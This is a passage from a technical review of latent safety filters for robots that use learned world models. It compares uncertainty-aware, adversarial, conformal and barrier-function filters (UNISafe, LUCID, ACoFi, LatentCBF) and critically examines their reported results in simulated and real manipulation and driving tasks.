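where κ is a positive constant and u is the disagreement about the transition that led to z. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a state with ℓ = +0.8 has a new margin of +0.3 if u = 0.2 and −0.4 if u = 0.9.

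Seo and colleagues then train the critic and the fallback policy on imagined rollouts with this margin. If the ensemble disagrees when the imagined car enters the rectangle, the margin is negative at that step, so the minimum over time stays negative even if the car then reappears somewhere safe. The critic can also learn which earlier states make entering the rectangle unavoidable, so the filter can turn the car away in time. A filter that only checked u for the next step might not react until the car was too close to turn.

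During use, the filter replaces an action if u exceeds ε or the critic's value is too low. If the fallback action also has u above ε, the robot stops and waits for help. Stopping is sensible for an arm that can safely hold still, but it would not help a machine that has to keep moving.

The new margin is never higher than the old one, so the exact value function can't be higher either. So even if the ensemble fails to flag an unfamiliar transition, the exact filter is no more permissive than one without the ensemble. But the filter also rules out unfamiliar states that are safe.

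### Results on a car, a stack of blocks and a Jenga tower

In the Dubins test without recorded failures, UNISafe rated 4.9% of unsafe states as safe and 6.9% of safe states as unsafe. Using the variance of the ensemble's means instead of the divergence changed these rates to 2.8% and 11.2%, so the divergence raised fewer false alarms but missed more unsafe states than the variance did. In driving tests, the car stayed safe in 96.7% of runs with the divergence and 93.8% with the variance.

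A second test used the usual round obstacle, with 1,000 careful recordings and 50 random ones. An ordinary latent safety filter rated 30% of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe rated 5% as safe. From 181 difficult starting states, the fallback policy stayed safe 63% of the time with the ordinary filter and 82% with UNISafe. Across all roughly 10,000 safe starting states, the ordinary filter did slightly better, at 98% against 97%.

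The advantage disappeared with 500 or more random recordings, when both critics had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 97%. UNISafe also had help in the Dubins tests from the car's true position, which a robot with only a camera would not know. Seo and colleagues used it to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the area covered by the data, because the car could safely leave that area.

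In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
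| Lower values for untried actions, no world model | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Lower values for untried actions, world model | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The divergence again made the filter less restrictive but not clearly safer. With a different task policy learned by imitation, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15% but increased unfinished runs from 4% to 28%. The ordinary filter increased failures to 51%.

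An alternative to filtering a task policy is to train it with lower rewards for uncertain transitions. A policy trained this way failed in 63% of runs on its own and in 26% with UNISafe as a filter.

In the third task, a real robot arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data were 480 successful recordings, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. They gave the ordinary filter a stricter threshold for the critic's value, but the tower fell in 82% of its runs, compared with 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe replaced 19% of the actions, and the ordinary filter replaced 8%.

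A difference this large is strong evidence that the uncertainty term helped. But four collapses in 50 runs are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to about 19%. The replay test also doesn't show whether the robot could still finish its move. Seo and colleagues kept the arrangement of the blocks fixed. They say the filter can flag a tower with a completely different arrangement as unfamiliar but cannot reliably protect it.

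### Randomness as an opponent

UNISafe addresses missing data, but its critic still averages over random outcomes. More recordings would not reveal hidden factors such as how oily the spatula in a robot's gripper is. LUCID (Seo and Bajcsy), which did well in the earlier comparison with averages and worst-of-ten sampling, represents these factors as an opponent that changes the world model's predictions.

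An opponent with complete freedom could make every action fail, so LUCID restricts it in two ways:

- Its predicted distribution f_d must stay close to the world model's f, with KL(f_d ‖ f) ≤ ε_KL.
- It may only rarely produce latent states that score above a threshold for unfamiliarity. A network trained on recorded latent states supplies the score.

For a Gaussian prediction, shifting the mean by δ without changing the standard deviation σ gives a divergence of δ²/(2σ²). The opponent can therefore shift the mean further where the world model predicts more varied outcomes. With ε_KL = 2, it could shift the mean by 2 cm where σ is 1 cm, and by 10 cm where σ is 5 cm.

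The second restriction checks only whether the latent state looks familiar, which was not enough to detect the jumping car. It is still useful here because, without it, the opponent could push predictions towards latent vectors that don't correspond to any real scene.

Both thresholds come from conformal calibration on held-out recordings. For ε_KL, Seo and Bajcsy measure the divergence between each prediction and the distribution that the encoder infers once the next image arrives. They then set the threshold from the largest divergence in each recording.

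The critic approximates

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over f_d of E[V(z′)] },

where f_d ranges over the distributions that the restrictions allow. Training involves three networks. The opponent changes the predictions to lower the critic's value and incurs a penalty when it exceeds its limits. The critic learns from the resulting rollouts, and the fallback policy learns actions that raise the value despite the opponent. The opponent learns faster than the fallback policy so that the policy always faces a strong challenge.

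Seo and Bajcsy changed the restrictions one at a time on the Dubins car, with the same steering flips and drift as in the earlier comparison.

| Restrictions on the opponent | Flips: unsafe rated safe | Flips: safe rated unsafe | Drift: unsafe rated safe | Drift: safe rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| No familiarity limit | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 75.9% |
| Half of ε_KL | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
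| Twice ε_KL | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Ordinary distance instead of KL | 0.0% | 79.0% | 25.0% | 0.1% |

A weaker opponent misses dangerous outcomes, while one with too much freedom makes failure look unavoidable even from safe states. Another test reversed the opponent's goal, so that it searched for the best plausible outcome. Without the familiarity limit, it chose unfounded predictions that the car was out of danger, and the critic rated 31.8% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5.9% with the limit.

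In the simulated task of sliding one block onto another, the team replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 combinations of mass, friction and bounciness. Without a filter, 10% of the demonstrations avoided failure under all 20 combinations. A filter that averaged outcomes raised this to 11%, and LUCID raised it to 77%. However, LUCID mostly turned failures into unfinished runs, so the overall success rate barely changed, from 33% to 34%.

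In LUCID's tests on real hardware, a robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. Seo and Bajcsy varied the friction by covering the spatula with different kinds of tape. They used the opponent to choose among eight action sequences proposed by a task policy. The success rate rose from 35% to 70%, with 20 runs per method. If the methods were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one comparison in 18.

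LUCID can't prepare a robot for outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. It also needs a model that predicts a probability distribution, so it does not apply directly to models such as DINO-WM that predict a single next state.

### Where world models hallucinate

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied these errors on a larger scale. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and kept ten more tasks for testing. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

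- *Perceptual:* the encoder represents an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one. For example, the reconstructed image of a new maze may contain the walls of an old one.
- *Action-marginalised:* the predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- *Scene-diverging:* a rollout includes an impossible event, such as the ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals that require no labels or extra training. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction moves during the last stages of its computation. The third is how much the prediction varies across random seeds. They divided each signal by the usual amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes otherwise look uncertain.

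On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with rollout accuracy, so predictions were usually less accurate when the signal was higher. These sequences came from the training tasks, so the correlation may differ in a new environment. Variation between seeds also includes real randomness, which the Jensen-Rényi divergence is designed to remove.

The paper attributes hallucination mainly to gaps in the data. Maps of four tasks show that the re-encoding error is concentrated in rarely visited areas. Further training that sampled all tasks, rather than all frames, equally often improved all three signals and made rollouts somewhat more accurate.

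For each of the ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang collected 50 recordings in several ways and retrained the model. They then planned actions with it and scored the results from 0 to 1. The score was 0.276 without new data, 0.325 when the re-encoding signal guided the data collection, and 0.362 with recordings from experts or human players. Recordings of random actions made the predictions much more accurate but lowered the planning score to 0.228. Each task had only three test episodes, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, data that improve predictions on average may not cover the actions a planner needs, and the same could be true of a fallback policy.

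### When the predictors agree and are wrong

An ensemble detects only errors on which its members differ. If five predictors share an error of 10 cm and each adds an individual error of about 1 cm, their disagreement is low even though every prediction is about 10 cm off. Adding more predictors trained the same way would not reveal the shared error.

All the networks in UNISafe's ensemble are trained on the same recordings, so their predictions can agree even when the dynamics have changed, as happened with the car that entered a slippery zone. The networks also share an encoder, so information it drops cannot make their predictions differ. With a perceptual hallucination, they may all start from the latent state of a familiar maze and give similar predictions for that maze.

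In UNISafe, the ensemble is separate from the world model that generates the rollouts, so its members can agree even when the world model is wrong. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble may not capture the world model's true uncertainty and that predictions for familiar transitions can still be wrong.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) checks predictions without an ensemble, using a network trained on real transitions to estimate how a predicted latent state would have to change to be a plausible successor of the current one. A large correction suggests a hallucination. Because the estimate also depends on the current state, it can in principle detect a car that jumps to a familiar place, which a check of the predicted state alone cannot.

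The method was tested in two simulated navigation tasks, with the half of the predictions that had the largest errors counted as wrong. A randomly chosen wrong prediction received a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one 80% of the time in the first task and 69% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the same network to correct predictions reduced single-step prediction error by only 6.4% and 3.0%, respectively.

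Alrasheed and colleagues explain that some errors replace one possible future with another. If the model predicts that the car will pass to the left of an obstacle that it will actually hit, the predicted scene may still be plausible. Their method can't correct such an error, and checking only whether the next state is possible will not detect it.

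## Adjusting the filter during use from observed errors

After the robot acts, the next camera image shows whether the world model's prediction was right. If a car has travelled farther than predicted, the model was wrong, even if every network in an ensemble made the same prediction. Two recent filters use such errors to become more conservative while the robot is running.

Both rely on adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) for data whose behaviour changes over time. They tested it on stock market volatility. Ordinary conformal calibration assumes that new examples resemble the old ones and fixes a threshold before use, while the adaptive version adjusts the threshold after every step.

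### A threshold that follows the errors

At each step, the system sets a threshold q_t, the level that a share 1 − α_t of its past errors do not exceed. If the new error is above q_t, the step is a miss and err_t = 1. Otherwise err_t = 0. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where α is the target share of misses and λ is the step size. The main experiments with both filters used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so a miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01.

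Suppose there are a great many past errors, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is then simply 1 − α_t, and four steps might go as follows:

| Step | α_t | Threshold | New error | Miss | Next α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | no | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.90 | yes | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.50 | no | 0.14 |

One miss cancels four steps without a miss, so α_t stays level only if one step in five is a miss.

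It also can't drift far. If α_t falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, the next step cannot be a miss, and α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the threshold is below every possible error and the next step must be a miss. So α_t always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. After T steps it has changed by λ times the difference between αT and the number of misses, which means that this difference is bounded too. Gibbs and Candès conclude that the share of misses differs from α by at most

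(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + λ) / (λT).

With the settings above and α_1 = 0.2, this is 17/T. The same argument gives a tighter upper limit of 0.2T + 5 on the number of misses.

The proof does not depend on where the errors come from, so the bound holds if the road turns icy, and even if an opponent chooses every error.

### What the average allows

The bound does not limit the chance of a miss at any particular moment. A car could drive for 80 steps without a miss, then have 20 misses in a row as it approaches a wall, and still meet a 20% target exactly.

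The threshold can produce the right long-run share of misses without containing any useful information. Setting it to infinity on four steps out of five, and below every possible error on the fifth, gives exactly 20% misses. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a predictor of this kind as a baseline and calls its output practically useless. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) points out that the guarantee comes from the update loop alone and holds even for random prediction sets, as long as the two extreme cases work as described. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) prove in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that the long-run share can be exactly right while the probability of a miss is wrong at every step.

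Tight control of the average can also make individual steps less reliable. With a constant λ, the threshold keeps moving even when the data distribution does not change. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that no algorithm avoids this problem entirely. The paper considers algorithms whose share of misses over T steps must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every possible sequence. Such an algorithm can still match the step-by-step accuracy of ordinary conformal calibration on data with a fixed distribution, up to a constant factor, when β is at most 1/2, but not when β is larger. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has β = 1, which is above this limit.

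### ACoFi: comparing the critic with its own target

Huriot and colleagues use these updates to set the threshold at which a latent safety filter switches to its fallback policy. They call the method adaptive conformal filtering, or ACoFi. It reuses the discounted target from the critic's training,

R_t = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min{ ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}) }.

The robot can compute R_t one step after acting, when the encoder has produced z_{t+1} from the new image. The error is max{ Q(z_t, a_t) − R_t, 0 }, which is positive only if the critic was more optimistic before the step than after it. The filter accepts a proposed action if

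Q(z_t, a_t) ≥ q_t + γε + (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t).

If the error then stays within q_t, R_t is at least γε + (1 − γ)ℓ(z_t). Since R_t is at most (1 − γ)ℓ(z_t) + γV(z_{t+1}), the next state's value is at least ε.

For example, with γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and a margin of 5, an action needs a Q of about 0.2 to pass when q_t is zero and about 0.7 when q_t is 0.5. An action with Q = 0.4 therefore passes only in the first case. After enough misses, q_t becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over regardless of what the task policy proposes.

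In the long run, the task policy's actions lead to a value below ε in at most a fraction α of all steps. The critic assigns this value, so a collision that it rates as safe does not count. The fraction is also of all steps, including those controlled by the fallback policy. Huriot and colleagues state that at least 1 − α of the task policy's own steps will keep the value at or above ε, but this doesn't follow, because the steps that fall below ε may all be the task policy's. In one of their experiments with α = 0.2, the fallback policy acted 42% of the time, so the bound would allow values below ε in about 35% of the task policy's steps.

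*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) argues that guarantees for such adaptive thresholds hold only on average over time, and proposes using sequential tests to certify safety buffers instead.

### ACoFi on two simulated cars

The first test used a Dubins car with two obstacles and a task policy that steered straight toward a goal. Random disturbances, absent from the training data, changed the car's speed, its steering or both. In the table, a low-value step is one where the critic's value was at most 0.1. The figures are averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps.

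| Disturbance | Low-value steps, no filter | Low-value steps, fixed threshold | Low-value steps, ACoFi | Fallback steps, fixed threshold | Fallback steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer low-value steps in every row, but it also intervened more often. A fixed filter with a higher threshold might have done as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

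The second test is better evidence for adaptation. In a Safety-Gymnasium task, a car used images to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. Over 1,000 steps, the fixed filter used its fallback policy 435 times and had 140 steps with a negative value. ACoFi with α = 0.2 used the fallback 424 times and had 36 such steps, so the improvement came from the timing of its interventions. Both filters cut the number of goals reached per run from 5.9 to about 1.2.

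Both tests used the critic's output to judge safety, so the figures are not collision counts. The critic was also trained on the true distance to the nearest obstacle, and a robot that has to recognise spills from images would not have that information.

### Searching around the next prediction

A critic trained on wrong rollouts may agree with its own target and still be wrong. Cao and Bansal, in *When World Models Lie*, therefore measure the world model's error directly. At each step, their filter does the following:

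1. Once the encoder has inferred z_t, the filter computes the error, which is the distance from the predicted latent state, e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖.
2. Adaptive conformal inference updates α_t and computes a new threshold q_{t+1} from the errors so far.
3. The world model predicts the next latent state ẑ_{t+1} for the proposed action.
4. The filter searches for the lowest critic value within a distance of min{q_{t+1}, q_max} from ẑ_{t+1}.
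5. The usual filter rule then applies to this lowest value.

The search in step 4 uses gradient descent, repeatedly moving the latent state in the direction that lowers V and returning it to the ball whenever it leaves. The search can stop before it reaches the lowest value of V in the ball, which makes the filter less cautious than intended.

The effect of the ball depends on how steep the critic is. If V changes by at most 0.1 per unit of latent distance, a radius of 2 can lower the value by at most 0.2. If V is flat around the prediction, even a large error barely changes the value. Cao and Bansal train the margin with the method that Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues developed to smooth it, which should make such flat regions less common.

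### The cap and what it costs

After a run of misses, q_{t+1} becomes infinite. Without the cap q_max, the ball would then contain every latent vector, and the filter would probably reject every action.

Cao and Bansal calibrate the cap, q_max, on whole held-out recordings, as UNISafe does for its threshold. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, at most a fraction α_traj of the errors in a new recording of the same kind exceed q_max. The filter starts with the full radius q_max because it has not yet observed any errors.

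The cap also removes the guarantee that needed no assumptions. An error larger than q_max always falls outside the ball, however often it occurs. The coverage theorem therefore assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration recordings. Under that assumption, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + 17/T,

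with the same α and λ as above.

For the simulated arm, α_traj was 0.1 and α_cal was 0.05. Over 100 steps, the theorem gives a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 47% of steps. On the real robot, both were 0.25, which gives a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 62% of steps. At 15 steps per second, 100 steps last less than seven seconds.

A slippery floor that is missing from the calibration recordings breaks the assumption. Cao and Bansal note that the filter can also break it if the recordings contain no recovery actions like those the filter triggers. Even where the theorem applies, it limits only how often the prediction error leaves the ball, not how often the robot fails.

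### A slippery zone, a vase and a tomato

The slippery-car experiment shows why the error signal matters. The world model was trained on 1,500 recordings that did not include the slippery zone, where the Dubins car moves 1.5 times as fast.

In the run that the paper analyses, the ordinary latent filter, ACoFi and UNISafe all failed to prevent a collision. UNISafe's ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold until the impact, and maps of the arena show about the same disagreement inside the slippery zone as around it. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the critic rated the car as increasingly safe. The distance between predicted and observed latent states rose sharply, which enlarged the ball, lowered the value and made the paper's filter turn the car in time. These results come from one run, so they do not give a failure rate.

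Ensemble disagreement can also mislead when the dynamics have not changed. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied rollouts from recurrent state-space models in four simulated movement tasks. When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, the models tended to drift back towards familiar latent regions. Disagreement fell there, even though the predictions were moving away from the true trajectory. A filter that checks each prediction against the next image corrects this drift during use, but its critic may still have learned from rollouts that drifted this way.

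In simulation, Cao and Bansal also tested a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data were 3,000 scripted recordings, 1,286 of them failures. Under the world model's normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When they changed the time step or delayed the images by up to four steps, their filter had the highest success rate, while UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished. Their filter also left more runs unfinished, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

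On real hardware, an arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The team replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with four filters, for a total of 480 runs:

- *Familiar throws:* all four filters prevented a significant number of failures.
- *A sudden jerk:* the ordinary filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many.
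- *Images delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second:* the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as the new one.

The last result is a difference of at most ten throws, with 20 failed throws per condition. The delay also favors this filter, because an old image differs from a current prediction whenever the scene has changed. The error stayed high throughout the delayed run that the paper shows, so general caution may explain part of the gain.

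The search raised the average computing time to about 40 ms per step, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the other filters. The robot runs at 15 steps per second, so 67 ms is available for each step.

### Errors that come late, mislead or never appear

Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive, and in some cases reacting one step later is too late. In the head-on example, the Dubins car moves at 1 m/s and has to turn before it is 1.025 m from the obstacle's centre. At 1.5 m/s with the same turning rate, its tightest circle has a radius of 1.2 m, and it has to turn before it is 1.20 m from the centre. Suppose the slippery zone begins 1.25 m from the centre. When the car enters, it could still escape by turning at once, but the filter has no prediction error to react to yet. One step straight ahead takes the car to 1.175 m, where a collision is unavoidable.

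A long history of small errors delays the reaction further, because the radius is a quantile of all past errors. Suppose the filter has recorded 100 small errors, α_t is 0.2, and every error from now on is large. Under the update rule, the radius reaches the size of the large errors only after four misses, about a quarter of a second at 15 steps per second. The slippery-car run did not test this, because the car entered the zone at step 10.

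The size of an error also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A change in lighting may move the latent state a long way without affecting safety, while a sweet sliding towards the edge of a bag may hardly move it. Because the ball grows equally in every direction, an error in predicting the background makes the filter search for dangers unrelated to that error.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that some latent vectors in the ball may not correspond to any real scene. The critic never trained on such vectors, so its values there are arbitrary, and a search for the lowest value will tend to find values that are too low. LUCID limits its simulated opponent to familiar-looking latent states for this reason. Cao and Bansal's only safeguard is the cap on the ball's radius, which also limits how far their filter can respond to a real error.

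The filter misses some other errors. The encoder uses the prediction ẑ_t when it infers z_t, so if it relies too heavily on that prediction, the measured error will be too small. A pan of wax that overheats without changing colour may match the predicted images at every step. The radius then shrinks just as it would if the model were right. Mootz and colleagues note that every monitor that measures model error from the latent state has the same limit.

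## Changing or replacing the unsafe action

When a filter rejects an action, it has to send the motors a different one. The simplest filters switch to the fallback policy until the task policy proposes an acceptable action. Others look for the smallest change that makes the proposed action acceptable. This choice strongly affects whether the robot still finishes its task.

### Two ways to test an action

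Before it can reject anything, a latent filter has to estimate where the proposed action leads. It can do this in two ways:

- *Predicted step:* the world model predicts the next latent state ẑ′, and the filter compares V(ẑ′) with the threshold ε.
- *Q test:* the filter compares Q(z, a) with ε and predicts nothing.

The two tests always agree if the model is exact, the critic is exact and undiscounted, and the present margin is above ε. When the model and critic are learned, the tests err for different reasons. The predicted step adds the world model's error, but the critic then only has to estimate how safe the fallback policy would be from ẑ′, which it was often trained to do. The Q test requires the critic to evaluate the task policy's action, which may be rare in its training data.

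*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the tests in three simulated tasks. A humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand, a Dubins car had to pass two obstacles, and another car had to reach a goal among hazards. The experiments used six image encoders and 50 episodes per setting. The table gives the number of time steps per episode spent in failure, averaged over the encoders.

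| Filter | Humanoid | Dubins car | Car among hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 8.2 | 61 |
| Q test, frozen encoder | 3.4 | 7.6 | 56 |
| Predicted step, frozen encoder | 4.3 | 7.5 | 59 |
| Q test, fine-tuned encoder | 3.4 | 4.7 | 32 |

With frozen encoders, neither test was clearly better. Testing the predicted step led to fewer violations in 10 of the 18 pairings of encoder and task, including all three tasks with the encoder that kept DINOv2's description of every image patch. With R3M, a network pre-trained on first-person videos, it led to 8.1 violations on the humanoid, compared with 1.9 for the other test. Tabbara and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the world model predicts with each encoder.

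Fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder alongside the critic, made more difference than the choice of test. It also changes the latent states, so the existing world model no longer fits them and only the Q test remains available. The team concludes that fine-tuning with the Q test is generally better, but the options they compare differ in both encoder and test. They name the Dubins car as an exception, although all six fine-tuned encoders had fewer violations there in their results.

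Of the 36 filters with frozen encoders, 12 had more violations than no filter, as did 2 of the 18 with fine-tuned encoders. The car among hazards also reached its goal less often with a filter. It did so in every episode without one, but on average in 44% of episodes with frozen encoders and 22% with fine-tuned ones.

Speed matters a great deal when a filter compares many alternative actions, but hardly at all when it checks a single proposed one, which took the slowest of these filters 19 ms, including the predicted step. In tests by Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues on a robot arm with a large world model, checking 10 actions with a predicted step took 41 ms and checking 30 took 115 ms, and the graphics card ran out of memory at 50. The Q test checked 7,600 actions in under 10 ms. Even if the filter uses only Q, a robot with a recurrent world model still has to run that model to keep z up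 to date.

### Thresholds, delays and stalled tasks

Nakamura and colleagues used the predicted step and a switch in their original latent safety filter, with ε = 0.4 in the block-lifting simulation and 0.3 on the real arm. These values are meaningful only on the scale of a particular critic. The choice of threshold can matter a lot. When they lowered the SQRL filter's risk threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of unfinished lifts rose from 4% to 70%. Their own filter left none of its 50 lifts unfinished at the one threshold they report.

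Part of the threshold has to cover delay. In the head-on Dubins example, the car moves 5 cm per step and must start turning at least 1.025 m from the obstacle's centre. If a command takes effect one step late, the filter must issue it at least 1.075 m from the centre, where the undiscounted V is about 0.04. A two-step delay raises this value to about 0.09. If the camera and computation take one step, a threshold of 0.04 therefore leaves no margin for the critic errors it was meant to absorb.

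A switch can also chatter, passing control rapidly back and forth between the task and fallback policies. Suppose ε = 0.1, each task action lowers the value by 0.03, and each fallback action raises it by 0.05. Once the value is near the threshold, the fallback policy acts on three of every eight steps. At 15 decisions per second, it intervenes five to six times per second, and the robot makes no further progress on its task.

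A common remedy is hysteresis, in which the filter returns control to the task policy only when the value has risen well above ε, say to 0.3. This makes switches rarer and interventions longer, but the robot still makes no progress if the task policy heads for the same place again.

In a test by Nakamura and colleagues, a person controlled the arm through a virtual-reality headset. When the person held the bag of sweets by its closed end and moved it from side to side, the filter slowed the movement without stopping it. A switch cannot blend two actions, so it presumably inserted fallback actions between the person's own. The filter did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end. The team lists the switch among the method's limitations because it acts only at the last moment and then steers away from danger as hard as it can, without regard to the task.

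### Correcting the action

LatentCBF, the filter that Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues built on their smoother margins, looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α ( Q(z, a_fallback) − ε ),

where a_fallback is the fallback policy's action and α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. This is the rule of a control barrier function in discrete time. Q(z, a_fallback) estimates how safe the robot could be from here, and α sets how much of that safety above ε an action has to preserve.

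Suppose the fallback action scores 0.8, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.7. An action then needs a score of at least 0.1 + 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.59. The filter corrects an action that scores 0.45, although a switch with a threshold of 0.1 would let it through.

With an exact, undiscounted critic, the surplus over ε can shrink by at most 30% per step. It can fall from 0.7 to 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24, but it never reaches zero, so the robot can approach the edge of the safe set only more and more slowly. At α = 0, the filter is no stricter than a switch, although it still picks the nearest acceptable action. At α close to 1, actions must be almost as safe as the fallback policy's.

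No formula gives the nearest acceptable action, so LatentCBF samples candidates. On the real arm, it draws 7,600 of them, mostly on lines between the task action, the fallback action and no movement. Some lines change the whole movement, and others change only one part of it, such as the vertical motion. The filter can therefore cancel a dangerous lift and keep the sideways motion that came with it. It executes the acceptable candidate closest to the task action, or the fallback action if no candidate is acceptable.

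This search depends more on the critic's accuracy than a switch does, because a switch only checks whether one action is safe. LatentCBF scores thousands of candidates, and a single overrated one near the task action is enough to produce a bad correction.

### Training the critic on task actions

A critic usually learns from imagined rollouts generated by the fallback policy, so its training data contains mostly cautious behaviour. If the fallback policy rarely lifts the bag or drags it along the table, few rollouts show the consequences of doing so. The critic then has to extrapolate to evaluate these actions, which are the ones a task policy proposes.

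LatentCBF uses eight-step rollouts from two policies. In half of them, the fallback policy chooses the actions. In the other half, the robot carries out the first eight steps of a plan from the task policy.

The paper is inconsistent about which next action the critic's training target uses. The formula takes it from the fallback policy, as in the safety Bellman equation, but the text says that each stored transition uses the next action from the policy that produced the rollout. If the text is followed, the critic would partly learn what happens when the task policy continues, and would undervalue actions from which the fallback policy could still recover. SQRL's critic had a similar problem.

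Mixing also means that LatentCBF, unlike the original latent safety filter, needs the task policy in advance and assumes that it stays the same. A different policy may propose actions that neither half of the rollouts contained.

### LatentCBF on a car and a bag of sweets

In simulation, a Dubins car had to pass between two obstacles under a task policy that avoided collisions in only 41% of runs. With the smooth margin, both the switch and LatentCBF prevented every collision in 100 runs. When they intervened, the switch changed the turning rate by 2.0 rad/s on average and LatentCBF changed it by 1.1 rad/s, a 45% reduction that the paper reports as smoother interventions.

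That figure compares two rules for the same critic. A switch with the ordinary margin changed actions by 1.5 rad/s on average and kept 97% of runs safe, so the improvement over the older filter is about 27%. The average covers only the steps on which a filter intervened. LatentCBF starts correcting earlier, and many small early corrections would lower the average even if total interference stayed the same. The average also doesn't measure chattering, which depends on how the action changes from one step to the next.

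Lowering α from 0.95 to 0.7 raised LatentCBF's average correction from 1.1 to 1.3 rad/s, as expected if later corrections have to be larger. With the ordinary margin, the average was 1.3 rad/s at both settings, so α had almost no effect.

On the real arm, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues first replayed a diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets. The switch allowed little movement in any direction, while LatentCBF let the arm slide the bag along the table. A version trained without the task policy's rollouts moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

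A task policy trained on demonstrations of both safe and unsafe grasps then tried to lift the bag, with 20 runs from each of three starting positions. A run counted as stalled if nothing spilled but the bag stayed on the table.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 of 60 | 0 | 23 |
| Switch, smooth margin | 0 | 37 | 23 |
| Nearest safe action, ordinary margin | 0 | 37 | 23 |
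| LatentCBF | 0 | 12 | 48 |

Safe lifts rose from 38% to 80%. The switch prevented every spill, but each one became a stall. The switch and LatentCBF used the same critic, so their results must differ because of how they intervened. The third row shows that the new rule didn't help without the smoother margin.

The size of the gain depends on the starting position, which the team chose to provoke particular behaviour. From the first position, where the task policy nearly always grasped the bag unsafely, LatentCBF completed all 20 lifts and the switch completed two. From the second, the task policy was already safe and no filter disturbed it. From the third, where the task policy wavered between grasps, LatentCBF completed eight lifts and the switch completed one. There, the corrections sometimes moved the arm into positions that the task policy's demonstrations didn't cover, and the policy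 couldn't continue the task.

Only the 40 runs from the first and third positions test whether LatentCBF prevents spills. Forty runs without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 7%.

### When the fallback policy fails

Every scheme so far relies on a fallback policy trained in the same world model as the critic. If the model underestimates how easily a bag tips, the fallback policy learns a recovery that is too gentle. That recovery still succeeds in imagined rollouts, so the critic rates the state as safe. Because the critic and the fallback policy share the model's error, this rating is no evidence that the recovery would work on the real robot.

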